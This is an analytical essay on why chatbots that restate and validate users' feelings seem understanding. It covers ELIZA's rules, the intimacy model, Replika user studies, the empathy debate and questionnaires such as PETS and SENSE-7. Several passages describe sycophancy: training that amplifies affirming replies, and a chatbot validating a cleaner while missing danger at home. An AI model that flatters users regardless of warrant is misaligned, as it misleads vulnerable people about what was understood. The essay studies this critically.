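# Feeling understood by chatbots that mirror users and validate their emotions

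## Being understood and feeling understood

Many people now talk to chatbots about their troubles, and some come away feeling understood. Suppose a hospital cleaner types one evening, "They've taken me off nights without even asking me. I can't stop crying." The chatbot replies that being shut out of a decision about her own working life would hurt anyone, and that her feelings make complete sense. She thanks it and feels a little better. She has not mentioned that she asked for nights because her partner drinks in the evenings and is violent when he drinks. The reply fits her message, but it addresses the hurt of not being consulted and misses her fear of being home with him in the evenings.

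*Perceived understanding* is the cleaner's own judgement that the chatbot has grasped her situation and feelings. Psychologists who study close relationships use a broader belief, perceived responsiveness, which also includes being valued and cared for. *Accuracy* is how well a reading of her matches what she actually thinks, feels or needs. She feels well understood, but the chatbot's reading of her is poor. A brusque nurse who asks whether she is safe at home, on the other hand, may have read her exactly and still leave her feeling interrogated.

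### Four senses of "understanding"

It is still too coarse to say that the chatbot failed to understand her, because the word covers at least four things.

Naming the emotion correctly is the least demanding of these. The chatbot's reply was half right, because she is upset, but it described her as hurt when she is frightened. Grasping the situation means knowing what the emotion is about and what is at stake, which here is that the rota decides whether she spends her evenings at home. Noticing what was left unsaid is harder still. Nobody could deduce from two sentences about shifts that her partner is violent, but crying that will not stop is a strong reaction to a new rota, and a listener who noticed that could ask why the night shifts mattered to her. Caring means that it matters to the listener whether she is safe.

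People often understand someone without caring much about them, or care without understanding. A surgeon may grasp a patient's situation perfectly and not much care, while a grandmother may care enormously and get everything wrong.

A machine can also have some of these kinds of understanding without the others, so "chatbots don't understand anything" is really several claims, and each needs its own argument. The absence of feeling in a computer bears on whether it cares, but leaves open whether it can tell fear from hurt. Showing that a program labels emotions well also doesn't establish what it would miss in the cleaner's message. Researchers can compare an emotion label with what the person reports feeling, a reading of the situation with the facts, and a missed danger with what a clinician would have spotted. They have no comparable check for caring, which is probably what most people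 have in mind when they insist that a machine cannot understand them.

### Restating and validating

The cleaner's chatbot sounds understanding because it restates what she wrote (*mirroring*) and tells her that her feelings are reasonable (*emotional validation*). People did both long before chatbots existed.

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, and the therapists of his school used restatement as part of reflective listening. The listener says what they think the speaker means, rather than repeating the speaker word for word, so that the speaker can confirm or correct it. A counsellor might say to the cleaner, "You're hurt that nobody asked you," and she might answer, "No, I'm not hurt. I'm scared." The method worked even though the counsellor guessed wrong, because the guess prompted her to say that she was scared.

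A chatbot's restatement has the same form as a counsellor's, and the user can correct it too. A current system will usually accept the correction and continue from it. But the user has to offer the correction, and she has no particular reason to if the reply already feels like understanding. A phrase like "that makes complete sense" also closes a question that the counsellor would have left open.

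Validating someone's feelings does not require endorsing their beliefs or plans. "Anyone would be upset by that" validates a feeling, while "Your manager did it to punish you" is a claim about the manager, and "hand in your notice tonight" is advice. The distinction is harder to draw when a feeling rests on a belief. If a man is enraged because he believes his neighbours are poisoning his water, and he is told that his rage makes sense, he may well hear that the poisoning makes sense too. A careful listener would say that it must be frightening to believe such a thing, which acknowledges his fear without agreeing that the water is poisoned.

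A validating reply such as "Your feelings make sense" also fits nearly any message about feelings, so the fact that it fits the cleaner's message is very weak evidence that the system took in anything particular to her.

### ELIZA

People have asked since the 1960s how simple a program can be and still make users feel understood. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people talked to through a typewriter connected to a mainframe computer. ELIZA took its vocabulary and rules from a separate file, called the script. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist.

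Weizenbaum explained the principle by imagining a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The method works for any sentence that begins "I am BLAH", "independently of the meaning of BLAH".

With the published script, a reader can follow a sentence from the paper's sample conversation, such as "My mother takes care of me", through the program.

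1. **Keyword.** The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary. It finds "my", which has a rank of 2. ("Mother" is there as well, but only with a tag that marks it as a family word.) The highest-ranking keyword decides which rules to try.
2. **Pronouns.** During the same scan the program swaps first and second person, which gives YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU.
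3. **Decomposition.** The first template listed under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The sentence fits. The template cuts it into five parts, of which the fourth is MOTHER and the fifth is TAKES CARE OF YOU.
4. **Reassembly.** Four stock replies belong to this template, and the program uses them in rotation. It has already used the first, so it takes the second, WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, and puts the fifth part in place of the number. Out comes WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU.

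Swapping comes before matching, as *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains, which is why the template contains YOUR when the user typed "my".

It is a good question, and a therapist might well ask it. But in the sample conversation, the program's four remarks about the woman's family are the four stock replies in the order the script lists them. If she had typed "My mother died last night" at the same point, the same rule would have produced WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED LAST NIGHT.

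Even so, ELIZA partly meets at least one of the four senses. One DOCTOR rule matches "I am" followed somewhere by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and its first reply is "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE" plus the matched word. This names an emotion in a limited way, since the user must name it first. The same rule answers "I am not sad any more" with "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD". The script also contains the reply "I UNDERSTAND", the last of four stock answers to a line in which "yes" is the leading keyword.

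Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what a boat is and has a purpose in asking. That assumption may be false, but Weizenbaum thought it did a great deal to preserve the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". In a later interview, quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he compared the effect to cocktail-party talk in which the listener does not fully understand what someone says.

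### What users made of it

There is much less evidence about ELIZA's users than about the program. The 1966 paper says that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but gives no numbers. The story people usually retell comes from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. The 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* draws a much stronger conclusion, that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

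A request for privacy is weak evidence that someone thinks a program understands them. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary understands them. In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum calls the story of the request an "anecdote" and describes the instructions for first-time users of DOCTOR. They were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never step out of the role. Some of their apparent involvement may therefore have come from following these instructions. When users did step out of the role, the replies quickly got worse.

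David Berry, in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), concludes that the secretary did use the system, but he has not been able to identify her. Later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the sample conversation, who is also anonymous, and Berry's team has discussed whether either figure might be fictional or a composite. The archive holds different versions of the sample conversation, with signs that Weizenbaum tidied it up for print. In a version dated 22 March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, and no mother is mentioned. How the program worked is better established. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that when programmers got the original code running again, it followed the 1966 conversation except in two places.

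The name "ELIZA effect" came later. Berry quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 defined it as people's readiness "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together. For the 1960s, the effect is best treated as a claimed tendency, because neither of Weizenbaum's papers reports how many users credited the program with understanding or compares them with people who talked to anything else. *If software is narrative* (Natale, 2019) argues that ELIZA became the centre of competing stories that went well beyond how the program worked.

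The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was one of the few people at the time to study conversations with chatbots closely. He worked with ELIZA and a related program, LYRIC, from 1967 to 1969. According to *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), he argued that the programs felt human because they exploited the ordinary practices people use to make sense of one another, not because users were deluded.

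Weizenbaum's other complaint about DOCTOR, which has aged better, was that it kept the conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings. The crucial test, Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, is whether a listener can "draw valid conclusions" from what someone tells it, and a program that conceals its misunderstandings never gets the information it would need to pass. The 1967 paper shows a revised ELIZA with a script that instead checks its interpretation with the user. A user gives the radius of a ball and asks for its area. The program asks whether to treat the ball as a circle, the user says no, and the program proposes a sphere before calculating. Restatement in Rogers's school had the same purpose of checking the listener's understanding. Because of such exchanges, Weizenbaum was willing to say that the programs "understood what they were being told", on the view that understanding is always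 relative to some purpose and that no human being has it absolutely either.

### How a language model comes to its replies

ELIZA used hand-written rules, including some about mothers, whereas a current chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values (often hundreds of billions). The network takes in the text so far, including the earlier conversation, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. If a user wrote three messages back that evenings at home were bad, that sentence could affect every word of the answer. ELIZA could draw on earlier messages only through a short list of stored remarks. Its failures therefore don't settle what a language model can understand,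 and calling a user's impression of being understood an "ELIZA effect" assumes, without showing it, that the impression is unwarranted.

The values come from training. Developers first adjust them until the network predicts a vast body of text well, consoling letters and advice columns included, and then until it imitates sample replies of the kind they want. After that, in the classic version of the method, come the ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score *r* such that

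P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

They then adjust the language model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. If two replies are equally good except that one is more affirming, and raters choose the affirming one 55% of the time, the difference in score is 0.2. At the theoretical optimum of this procedure, training multiplies the odds of the affirming reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that initially gave each reply half the time would give the affirming one about 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, and real replies differ in many ways at once, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the behavior of any actual product.

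There is some reason to expect this taste, since raters see the cleaner's two sentences and know nothing about her partner. The warm reply looks kind and complete to them, while a bare question about what the night shifts had meant to her may seem evasive. Users' own ratings do not obviously help, because the cleaner would probably have given the warm reply a thumbs-up. Both kinds of rating measure how the reply came across, which is closer to perceived understanding than to accuracy.

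Developers can counter over-affirmation by telling raters to mark flattery down, or by replacing some of the human ratings with another model's judgements against written principles. They can also test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user whether or not affirmation is warranted. Several experiments have measured its effects on people. But someone has to decide to take these steps, because the cleaner's thumbs-up does not reveal the mistake.

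## Why mirroring and validation feel like understanding

The hospital cleaner felt better after a reply that missed what frightened her. In 1988, the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed a model of how two people become close. It helps explain her reaction, although they didn't develop it for conversations with chatbots.

### From disclosure to closeness

The process starts when one person tells another something personal, which may be a fact ("They've taken me off nights") or a feeling ("I can't stop crying"). According to the model, sharing feelings should bring people closer than sharing facts, because feelings give the listener something more central to the speaker to accept or reject. The listener then responds, perhaps by showing emotion or disclosing something in return. The speaker judges whether the listener has understood her, accepts her and cares about her, and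 these judgements together make up *perceived responsiveness*. If they are favourable, she feels closer to him and will probably tell him more next time. Over many conversations, these exchanges form a general sense of how close the relationship is.

Reis and Shaver thought that closeness depended more on how the speaker interpreted the exchange than on what she disclosed or what the listener said. If a friend gives an insightful answer but sounds impatient, she may not feel understood. It follows that a friend who misunderstands her can still make her feel closer to him, as long as she doesn't notice.

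*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model with diaries. In the larger of its two studies, 89 American students filled in a form after every interaction of ten minutes or more for two weeks, and the researchers analysed 3,955 one-to-one interactions. Students felt closer to a partner when they also felt understood, accepted and cared for (an average correlation of 0.59 within each student's records). Disclosing emotions also predicted closeness, but disclosing facts did not once the researchers controlled for emotional disclosure and for what the partner had disclosed.

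Perceived responsiveness explained only part of the effect, though. When the researchers held it constant, the standardised effect of a student's own disclosure on closeness fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Some of the closeness that chatbot users report may therefore come simply from the act of confiding.

Only the students gave ratings. Nobody asked their partners what they had understood, so the ratings don't show whether the students who felt understood actually were. The students' ratings of feeling understood and feeling accepted were also strongly correlated (0.81). This may be because people who understand us also tend to accept us. But the two feelings may also be hard to tell apart, in which case people will feel somewhat understood by a listener who only validates them.

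These steps require only a disclosure and a response that the speaker takes to be understanding, validating and caring, so the listener need not be a person. Restating the speaker's words suggests that the listener understood them, saying "anyone would be upset" suggests acceptance, and a warm tone suggests care. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply the model to chatbots and conclude that the conditions hold for at least some people. In one experiment they review, participants told a secret to either a human or a chatbot, and coders found the disclosures equally intimate. In another, participants talked about something stressful, and their stress fell most when the chatbot combined emotional validation with a disclosure of its own, which had to be fictional because a chatbot has no life to disclose.

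Reis and Shaver's model only partly fits chatbots. It describes a process in which each person comes to know the other, but Smith and colleagues point out that users cannot affect a chatbot in anything like the way it affects them. The model explains how a user comes to feel close to a chatbot, but it would be a stretch to call the result intimacy in the original sense.

### Knowing that it does not care

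Users who feel understood by a chatbot often know that they are talking to software. In late 2022, Marriott and Pitardi collected 321 posts, with their replies, from a Reddit forum for Replika, a companion chatbot, and then interviewed 21 users. One commenter knew "in the back of my head that she's an AI", and added that "she does genuinely make me happy". An interviewee said "she just gets me". Another found the conversations a bit boring because the chatbot mostly agreed with everything.

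Smith and colleagues use the term *dual consciousness*, borrowed from earlier work, for knowing that a chatbot cannot care while feeling connected to it anyway. In one possible explanation they describe, people respond automatically to anything that behaves like a person, which is why they tend to be polite to computers, and they remember that it is a machine only when they reflect. Reflection can weaken the sense of connection, but lonely people may skip it.

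Clumsy replies seem to prompt this reflection. In *Before and After Lockdown*, Lopez Torres (2023) interviewed 20 people who had used Replika for at least three months. One compared its forgetfulness to talking with a mother in the late stages of Alzheimer's, and had lowered their expectations to match. Many ignored canned replies in casual chat but found them disruptive when they wanted to confide in it. Current systems give far fewer clumsy replies, so users have fewer occasions to step back. Both studies recruited people from enthusiast forums, and they show that dual consciousness is possible but not how common it is.

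Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), suggest that people can feel cared for by a chatbot in much the same way that viewers get caught up in the lives of television characters they know to be invented. This is a plausible account of the feeling, but it leaves out the chatbot's influence on users' decisions. Unlike a television character, a chatbot can answer a user's questions about her own marriage, and she might go back to a violent partner because it seemed to approve.

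A user also can't judge whether a chatbot has read her correctly just from knowing that it does not care. The cleaner could know that the chatbot has no feelings and still believe that it had correctly worked out why the new rota upset her, so reminding her that she is talking to a machine would only repeat what she already knows.

### Why a good paraphrase is usually evidence

Between people, an accurate paraphrase is fairly good evidence of understanding, because it is hard to produce without paying attention. A colleague who has been looking at his phone can say "that sounds rough", but to say "so you could live with losing the shifts, but not with hearing about it from a noticeboard", he has to have followed the story and worked out what the speaker minded. Some people bluff well, and some careful listeners still get it wrong, but attention and understanding go together often enough that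 people have good reason to trust the feeling of being understood that a good paraphrase gives them.

A language model can produce the same sentence just as easily whether its interpretation is right or wrong. Unlike ELIZA's echoes, the sentence is based on the whole message. But the cleaner's message contained no information about her partner, so a fluent restatement of it couldn't either.

In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton offers one explanation of why chatbots' replies sound so apt. He compares them to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair, and their average was remarkably close. Thornton thinks a language model similarly combines the comforting words of countless people and averages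 out their individual mistakes.

The comparison with Galton's crowd explains the polish of the chatbot's replies better than it would explain their accuracy. Galton's crowd were all guessing the weight of the same ox, while the people who wrote the letters and posts in the training text were consoling different people about different troubles. A blend of what they wrote should suit the usual case. Most people who lose their shifts without warning probably are hurt that nobody asked them, but the cleaner was crying about something else.

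### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a listener reads people correctly with probability *p*. When the reading is right, the speaker feels understood with probability *a*, and when it is wrong, with probability *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the listener has read her correctly, given that she feels understood, is

P(right | feels understood) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The numbers that follow are made up. Let a human listener and a fluent system both read people correctly 60% of the time. The human makes people feel understood in 80% of the conversations where the reading is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. For the system, the figures are 90% and 80%. Out of 100 conversations with each:

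| | Human listener | Fluent system |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the person feels understood | 48 | 54 |
| Right, but the person does not | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong, but the person feels understood | 12 | 32 |
| Wrong, and the person does not | 28 | 8 |
| Chance of a right reading, given the feeling | 48/60 = 0.80 | 54/86 = 0.63 |

The system makes 86 people feel understood and the human only 60, so the system would get much higher ratings. But the system misread 32 of those 86 people, while the human misread 12 of the 60. Feeling understood by the human raises the chance of having been read correctly from 0.60 to 0.80, while feeling understood by the system raises it only to about 0.63. Someone who trusts the feeling as much with the system as they have learned to with other people will be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

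A run of warm replies isn't much evidence of understanding either. Each one multiplies the odds that the chatbot has read the user correctly by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so five in a row would raise the probability to 0.73 if they were independent evidence. They usually aren't, because a misreading in the first reply tends to carry over into the next four.

The result depends heavily on the invented figures, some of which may be badly off. The system may read people more accurately than the human does. If it were right 80% of the time, 82% of the people who felt understood would be correct, which is barely more than the 80% of all users it read correctly. So the example gives no reason to think that systems misread people often. It shows only that, if misread users feel nearly as well understood as the others, their feelings are a poor way to tell whether the system has understood them.

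Follow-up questions could also make feeling understood a better sign of a correct reading. Suppose the system asked questions, such as what the night shifts had meant to the cleaner, and these exposed its mistake in half of the 32 conversations where a misread person felt understood. If those 16 people then stopped feeling understood, the chance that the system had read someone correctly when they felt understood would rise to 54/70, or 0.77. If the system instead corrected its reading and they still felt understood, the chance would rise to 70/86, or 0.81, slightly higher than for the human.

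The wording matters for the same reason, since the cleaner can correct a specific guess more easily than "your feelings make sense", which gives her nothing to correct. A system that made more specific guesses would probably please fewer of the people it misread, but its users would have better reason to trust the feeling of being understood. Human listeners may also be worse than the example assumes. A polite person can nod through a story without following it, and a therapist with a stock of good phrases may have figures closer to the system's than to the colleague's.

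### The dispute over artificial empathy

Some psychologists think that all this misses what people want from a listener. Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued this in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She starts from the *label effect*, in which people rate an empathic reply lower once they learn that an AI wrote it. Perry's explanation is partly that people want someone to share their pain or joy, and they lose any sense of this when they learn that a machine produced the words. She also argues that because human empathy is tiring and limited, offering it to someone shows that they matter, while a chatbot's reply doesn't show this because it takes no effort.

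The point about shared feeling is persuasive, but sharing a feeling is different from understanding it. Few people would say that a chatbot feels their pain, and someone who wants company in her grief has good reason to be disappointed. In Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you*, Perry accepts that chatbots can express cognitive empathy, which means taking another person's perspective, and says they are faking only when they claim to feel someone's pain. The argument therefore leaves open whether a user who feels understood by a chatbot is right. It is also too strong as a psychological claim, because the Replika users knew they were talking to a chatbot and still felt a connection.

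Effort can be evidence of care or of understanding. A friend who stays on the phone with the cleaner until midnight shows that she matters to him, but this is much weaker evidence that he has understood her. A reply is evidence of understanding only if it is harder to produce when the listener has misread the speaker. That difference is the gap between 80% and 30% in the invented example, and a reply that takes little effort could have it too. Perry's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's warmth shows care, but a weaker reason to doubt that its paraphrases show comprehension.

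The label effect might be a sensible correction. If someone knows that chatbots sound understanding whatever they are told, then learning that a chatbot wrote the reply should make her treat its fluency as weaker evidence that it understood her. Lower ratings alone can't show whether she misses the human effort, doubts that the chatbot understood her, or just dislikes machines.

### Replies to Perry

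The Lund University philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke object in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) that Perry makes the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. They argue that a parent's empathy for a child is worth having even if the child doesn't believe in it, and that therapy can be good for people who distrust therapists. That seems right about the value of empathy, but it does little to support the case for chatbots, since the same reasoning implies that a user's belief cannot make a chatbot's empathy genuine.

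Tagesson and Stenseke also argue that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Participants who expected a caring AI perceived it as more empathetic. Tagesson and Stenseke take this as a reason to expect that people will come to accept artificial empathy, and they may be right. But the experiment is also evidence that perceived empathy can have little to do with the system itself, since a sentence of introduction changed how empathetic the AI seemed without improving its grasp of anyone's situation.

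They counter the argument from effort with research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people being hugged would hardly think less of the huggers after learning what they believed. This is a guess about the recipients, because the research changed the beliefs of the people giving empathy. And even someone who believes that empathy is unlimited has limited time to comfort a friend.

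Their most forward-looking suggestion is a personalised system that treats its own user as more important than anyone else. This would address the complaint that a chatbot responds to everybody alike, but Smith and colleagues point out that people like to be chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise, and a chatbot's interest in its user would still be automatic. They cite an experiment in which participants talked for 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants found the human partners more responsive and more likeable. This result fits the idea about being chosen, but a simpler explanation that also fits is that the Replika of the time was not very good at conversation.

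Inzlicht and colleagues ask how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, rather than whether AI can really be empathic. They reason that more people may flourish if more people feel heard and cared for. They also think that AI avoids some common human failings. In their informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire, shy away from strangers or favour one group over another. Those tests show that it expresses empathy consistently, but a system can do that even when it has misread people's situations.

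There are good reasons to study empathy from the recipient's side. Earlier research had mostly studied the people who provide it, and a lonely person who feels less alone at two in the morning has gained something, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. But it is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. If researchers ask the cleaner whether she felt heard, she will say yes, and they will record a success even though she stayed at home with a violent man that evening. Inzlicht and colleagues note that the risk of inaccurate empathy is always present, warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, and want research on when empathic expressions improve well-being and when they reduce it. They also call it an open empirical question whether people need to feel that somebody made an effort for them. Their praise therefore depends on evidence about what happens to people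 afterwards, which ratings of the replies can't provide.

### Empathy as a forecast

Perry has since made the argument from effort more specific. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy partly because it helps them predict the future of a relationship. When a friend responds with real empathy, the recipient revises her expectations about how close they are and how much she can count on him later. She learns less from empathy that is low-effort, automated or outsourced. This would explain why people also rate human messages lower when they believe an AI has edited them, since the sender may have put in very little work.

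For the cleaner, the difference is practical. If a friend drops everything to listen, she has some reason to think he would also let her sleep on his sofa. She already knew the chatbot would answer whenever she wrote, and its reply, however well it reads, is no evidence that anyone would give her a place to sleep.

The evidence so far that people value effort in empathy is stronger than the evidence that they value empathy as a sign of future help. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, a conference talk in May 2026, Perry reported experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder put in. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people saw in a response. But people could value effort because it suggests future help, because it shows that they matter now, or because a listener who tries harder is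 more likely to have understood. A study could test the first explanation by telling participants that they will never meet the responder again. If people value empathy mainly as a sign of future help, they should then value the responder's effort much less. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since people treasure the kindness of a nurse or a fellow passenger whom they never expect to see again.

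Perry and Inzlicht, who had taken opposite sides, have since written a review with two colleagues. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) finds that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, rate it lower when they think an AI wrote it, and still prefer to get empathy from humans. The higher ratings support Inzlicht's view that AI can make people feel heard, and the preference for humans supports Perry's view that people want something more than the words. A general mistrust of machines may also explain some of the drop in ratings when people think an AI wrote the words, according to a summary of the review in APS Observer's *Teaching* column, and that mistrust could fade as people get used to chatbots.

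If the forecasting account is even partly right, comfort from a chatbot could have a downside that the user never notices. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people with constant access to undemanding sympathy will seek less empathy from one another and give less of it. Asking a friend for support is an imposition, and the friend may answer with unwanted advice. But the cleaner's friend might have asked why she needed the nights, and she would have found out whether he had a sofa. Short experiments on single replies cannot show whether chatbots displace such conversations over months or years.

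## How perceived understanding is measured and whether it tracks accuracy

The invented example of the two listeners depended on how often people feel understood when the listener has read them correctly and how often they do when the listener has misread them. To estimate these rates for a real chatbot, researchers would have to measure, in the same conversations, whether users felt understood and how accurately the chatbot read them. Several questionnaires measure the feeling. Psychologists also have ways to score accuracy, but they developed them for conversations between people, and chatbot studies rarely use anything similar.

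### The questionnaires

Scales of perceived responsiveness come from research on couples. People usually use them to rate a partner in general, such as whether the partner sees and values them as they are. Other studies use a few questions about the present moment. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate the statement "I feel understood by others right now" from 0 to 10, then averaged that score with ratings of how cared for they felt and whether they had recently expressed their true feelings.

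Feeling heard is more specific, because it arises from a particular conversation. On the scale that Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) developed in *Feeling heard*, people rate eight statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), including "I felt heard by the other", "the other tried to put him/herself in my shoes" and "we understood each other". Two statements are negative, so researchers reverse their ratings before averaging. One of these is that the other person was more concerned with themselves than with what the speaker said. A chatbot should do well on that statement regardless of how much it has understood, because it has no troubles of its own to bring up.

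Roos and colleagues expected feeling heard to have five components (being able to speak freely, attention, empathy, respect and common ground). But when 194 Dutch adults rated a remembered online conversation, those who felt heard tended to rate all five highly. The components correlated so strongly, at 0.69 to 0.99, that a single factor described the final scale well.

*Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) presents a ten-item questionnaire for rating machines, narrowed down from 100 candidate items based on expert interviews. Users answer each item with a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), and the score is usually the average. Six items, such as "The system considered my mental state", measure emotional responsiveness. The other four form a factor called understanding and trust. Three of these are about whether the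 system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the system".

The hospital cleaner could truthfully set those first three sliders near 100. The fourth has a different problem, because a chatbot that gains people's trust will score higher on "understanding" even if they think it understood them no better than before.

PETS scores also vary with how a chatbot presents itself. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" scored 55.6, against 45.8 for one that displayed none. Culture may also affect scores. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Chinese versions with 400 participants. The two groups gave empathic systems equivalent ratings, but Chinese participants rated unempathic systems substantially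 higher. The same two chatbots could therefore receive closer scores in China.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed instrument. Employees of a large technology company rated a chatbot on seven dimensions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), both for each reply and for the whole conversation.

| Dimension | What the user rates |
|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Whether it recognised their feelings |
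| Cognitive understanding | Whether it grasped their point of view, goals and intentions |
| Response appropriateness | Whether it adapted to them, for instance in when it gave advice |
| Prosocial expression | Whether it showed concern and a wish to help |
| Interest | Whether it showed curiosity and attention |
| Contextual understanding | Whether it took their particular circumstances into account |
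| Relational continuity | Whether it recalled and used what they had said before |

The first two dimensions and the sixth are close to the senses of understanding that the cleaner's case separates, but users hardly separated them. Across 695 conversations, the seven ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Users who found a chatbot caring mostly thought it had grasped the situation too, although in 8% of the replies to which all seven dimensions applied, they rated at least one dimension poor and another good. If people answer every question about understanding from the same general impression, adding more questions won't do much to reveal a misreading.

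### Five evenings with a friendly chatbot

In a study by Ho and colleagues, 52 participants recruited at a Singapore university chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes on five consecutive evenings, after giving it a standard prompt that made it friendly. For another five evenings, they wrote a journal in a word processor. About half chatted first, and everyone had two days off between the two activities. At the end of each week, they filled in the PETS.

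Participants' average score was 67.8 after chatting and 51.6 after journaling. The average difference was about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the individual differences (*d* = 0.74). That is a large change for so little conversation, and the order of the weeks is unlikely to explain it because it was randomized.

The comparison is odd, though, because journaling involved no AI. Participants rated a chatbot they had just talked to in one week and AI in general, perhaps from memory, in the other. Ho and colleagues also took no measurements at the start, so the difference doesn't show how much chatting raised anyone's score above its usual level. A cold or dull chatbot would have made a better comparison.

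Participants' trust in AI, measured on a separate scale, was almost the same after both weeks. The ratings that included feeling understood by other people didn't differ significantly either. Self-esteem was slightly lower after chatting, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just reached significance. The result fits the theory that a few warm exchanges are enough to make a system seem understanding. But nobody asked participants what they had meant or felt during the conversations, so the 67.8 doesn't measure how well ChatGPT understood them.

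### Who does the rating

Only recipients can say whether they felt understood. But collecting their ratings is slow, and many studies instead have outsiders or a language model rate the transcripts.

An outsider can't see what the recipient was hoping for. One user in Suh and colleagues' study marked a chatbot down for not offering videos, which the user had never asked for. But an outsider may notice something the recipient has missed. Someone who works with victims of domestic violence might read the cleaner's conversation and wonder why the chatbot never asked what the night shifts meant to her. This is why tests of whether systems recognise risk depend on outside judgement.

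Language models have so far been poor substitutes for recipients' own ratings. In *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024), people discussed a news article with a person or a chatbot and then rated their partner's empathy. GPT-4o rated the same conversations. On average, both participants and GPT-4o rated the chatbots below the humans, and the paper describes the two sets of ratings as aligned. But across individual conversations, the correlation between GPT-4o's rating and the participant's was only 0.06 for chatbots and 0.20 for humans.

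The study asked users whether their partner "had genuine empathy". Some may have said no because the messages were labelled "Bot", however well the chatbot understood them. The gap between humans and chatbots was much smaller on questions about whether the partner could see the user's point of view (2.66 against 2.33, on a scale from 0 to 4). Researchers who want to measure perceived understanding should therefore avoid asking about empathy in general.

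Suh and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge and got better results, with a correlation of 0.37. It chose the same one of the five levels as the user 48.7% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Giving every conversation the same rating would have done about as well on these two measures, because users' ratings were mostly high. Of the 672 conversations, users rated 314 "very good", 290 "good" and 48 "neutral". Always choosing "very good" would have matched the user 47% of the time, and always choosing "good" would have come within one level 97% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but no model can tell that a user wanted videos if the transcript doesn't mention it.

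It also matters whether people rate one reply or a whole conversation, because an experiment that shows people a single polished reply can't measure the effect of a poor one later on. Conversations in Suh and colleagues' study averaged ten turns, and users considered empathy relevant to fewer than half of the replies. A single poor reply was associated with a much lower rating for the whole conversation (*d* = 1.14). Users rated the replies just before they rated the conversation, so this association may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

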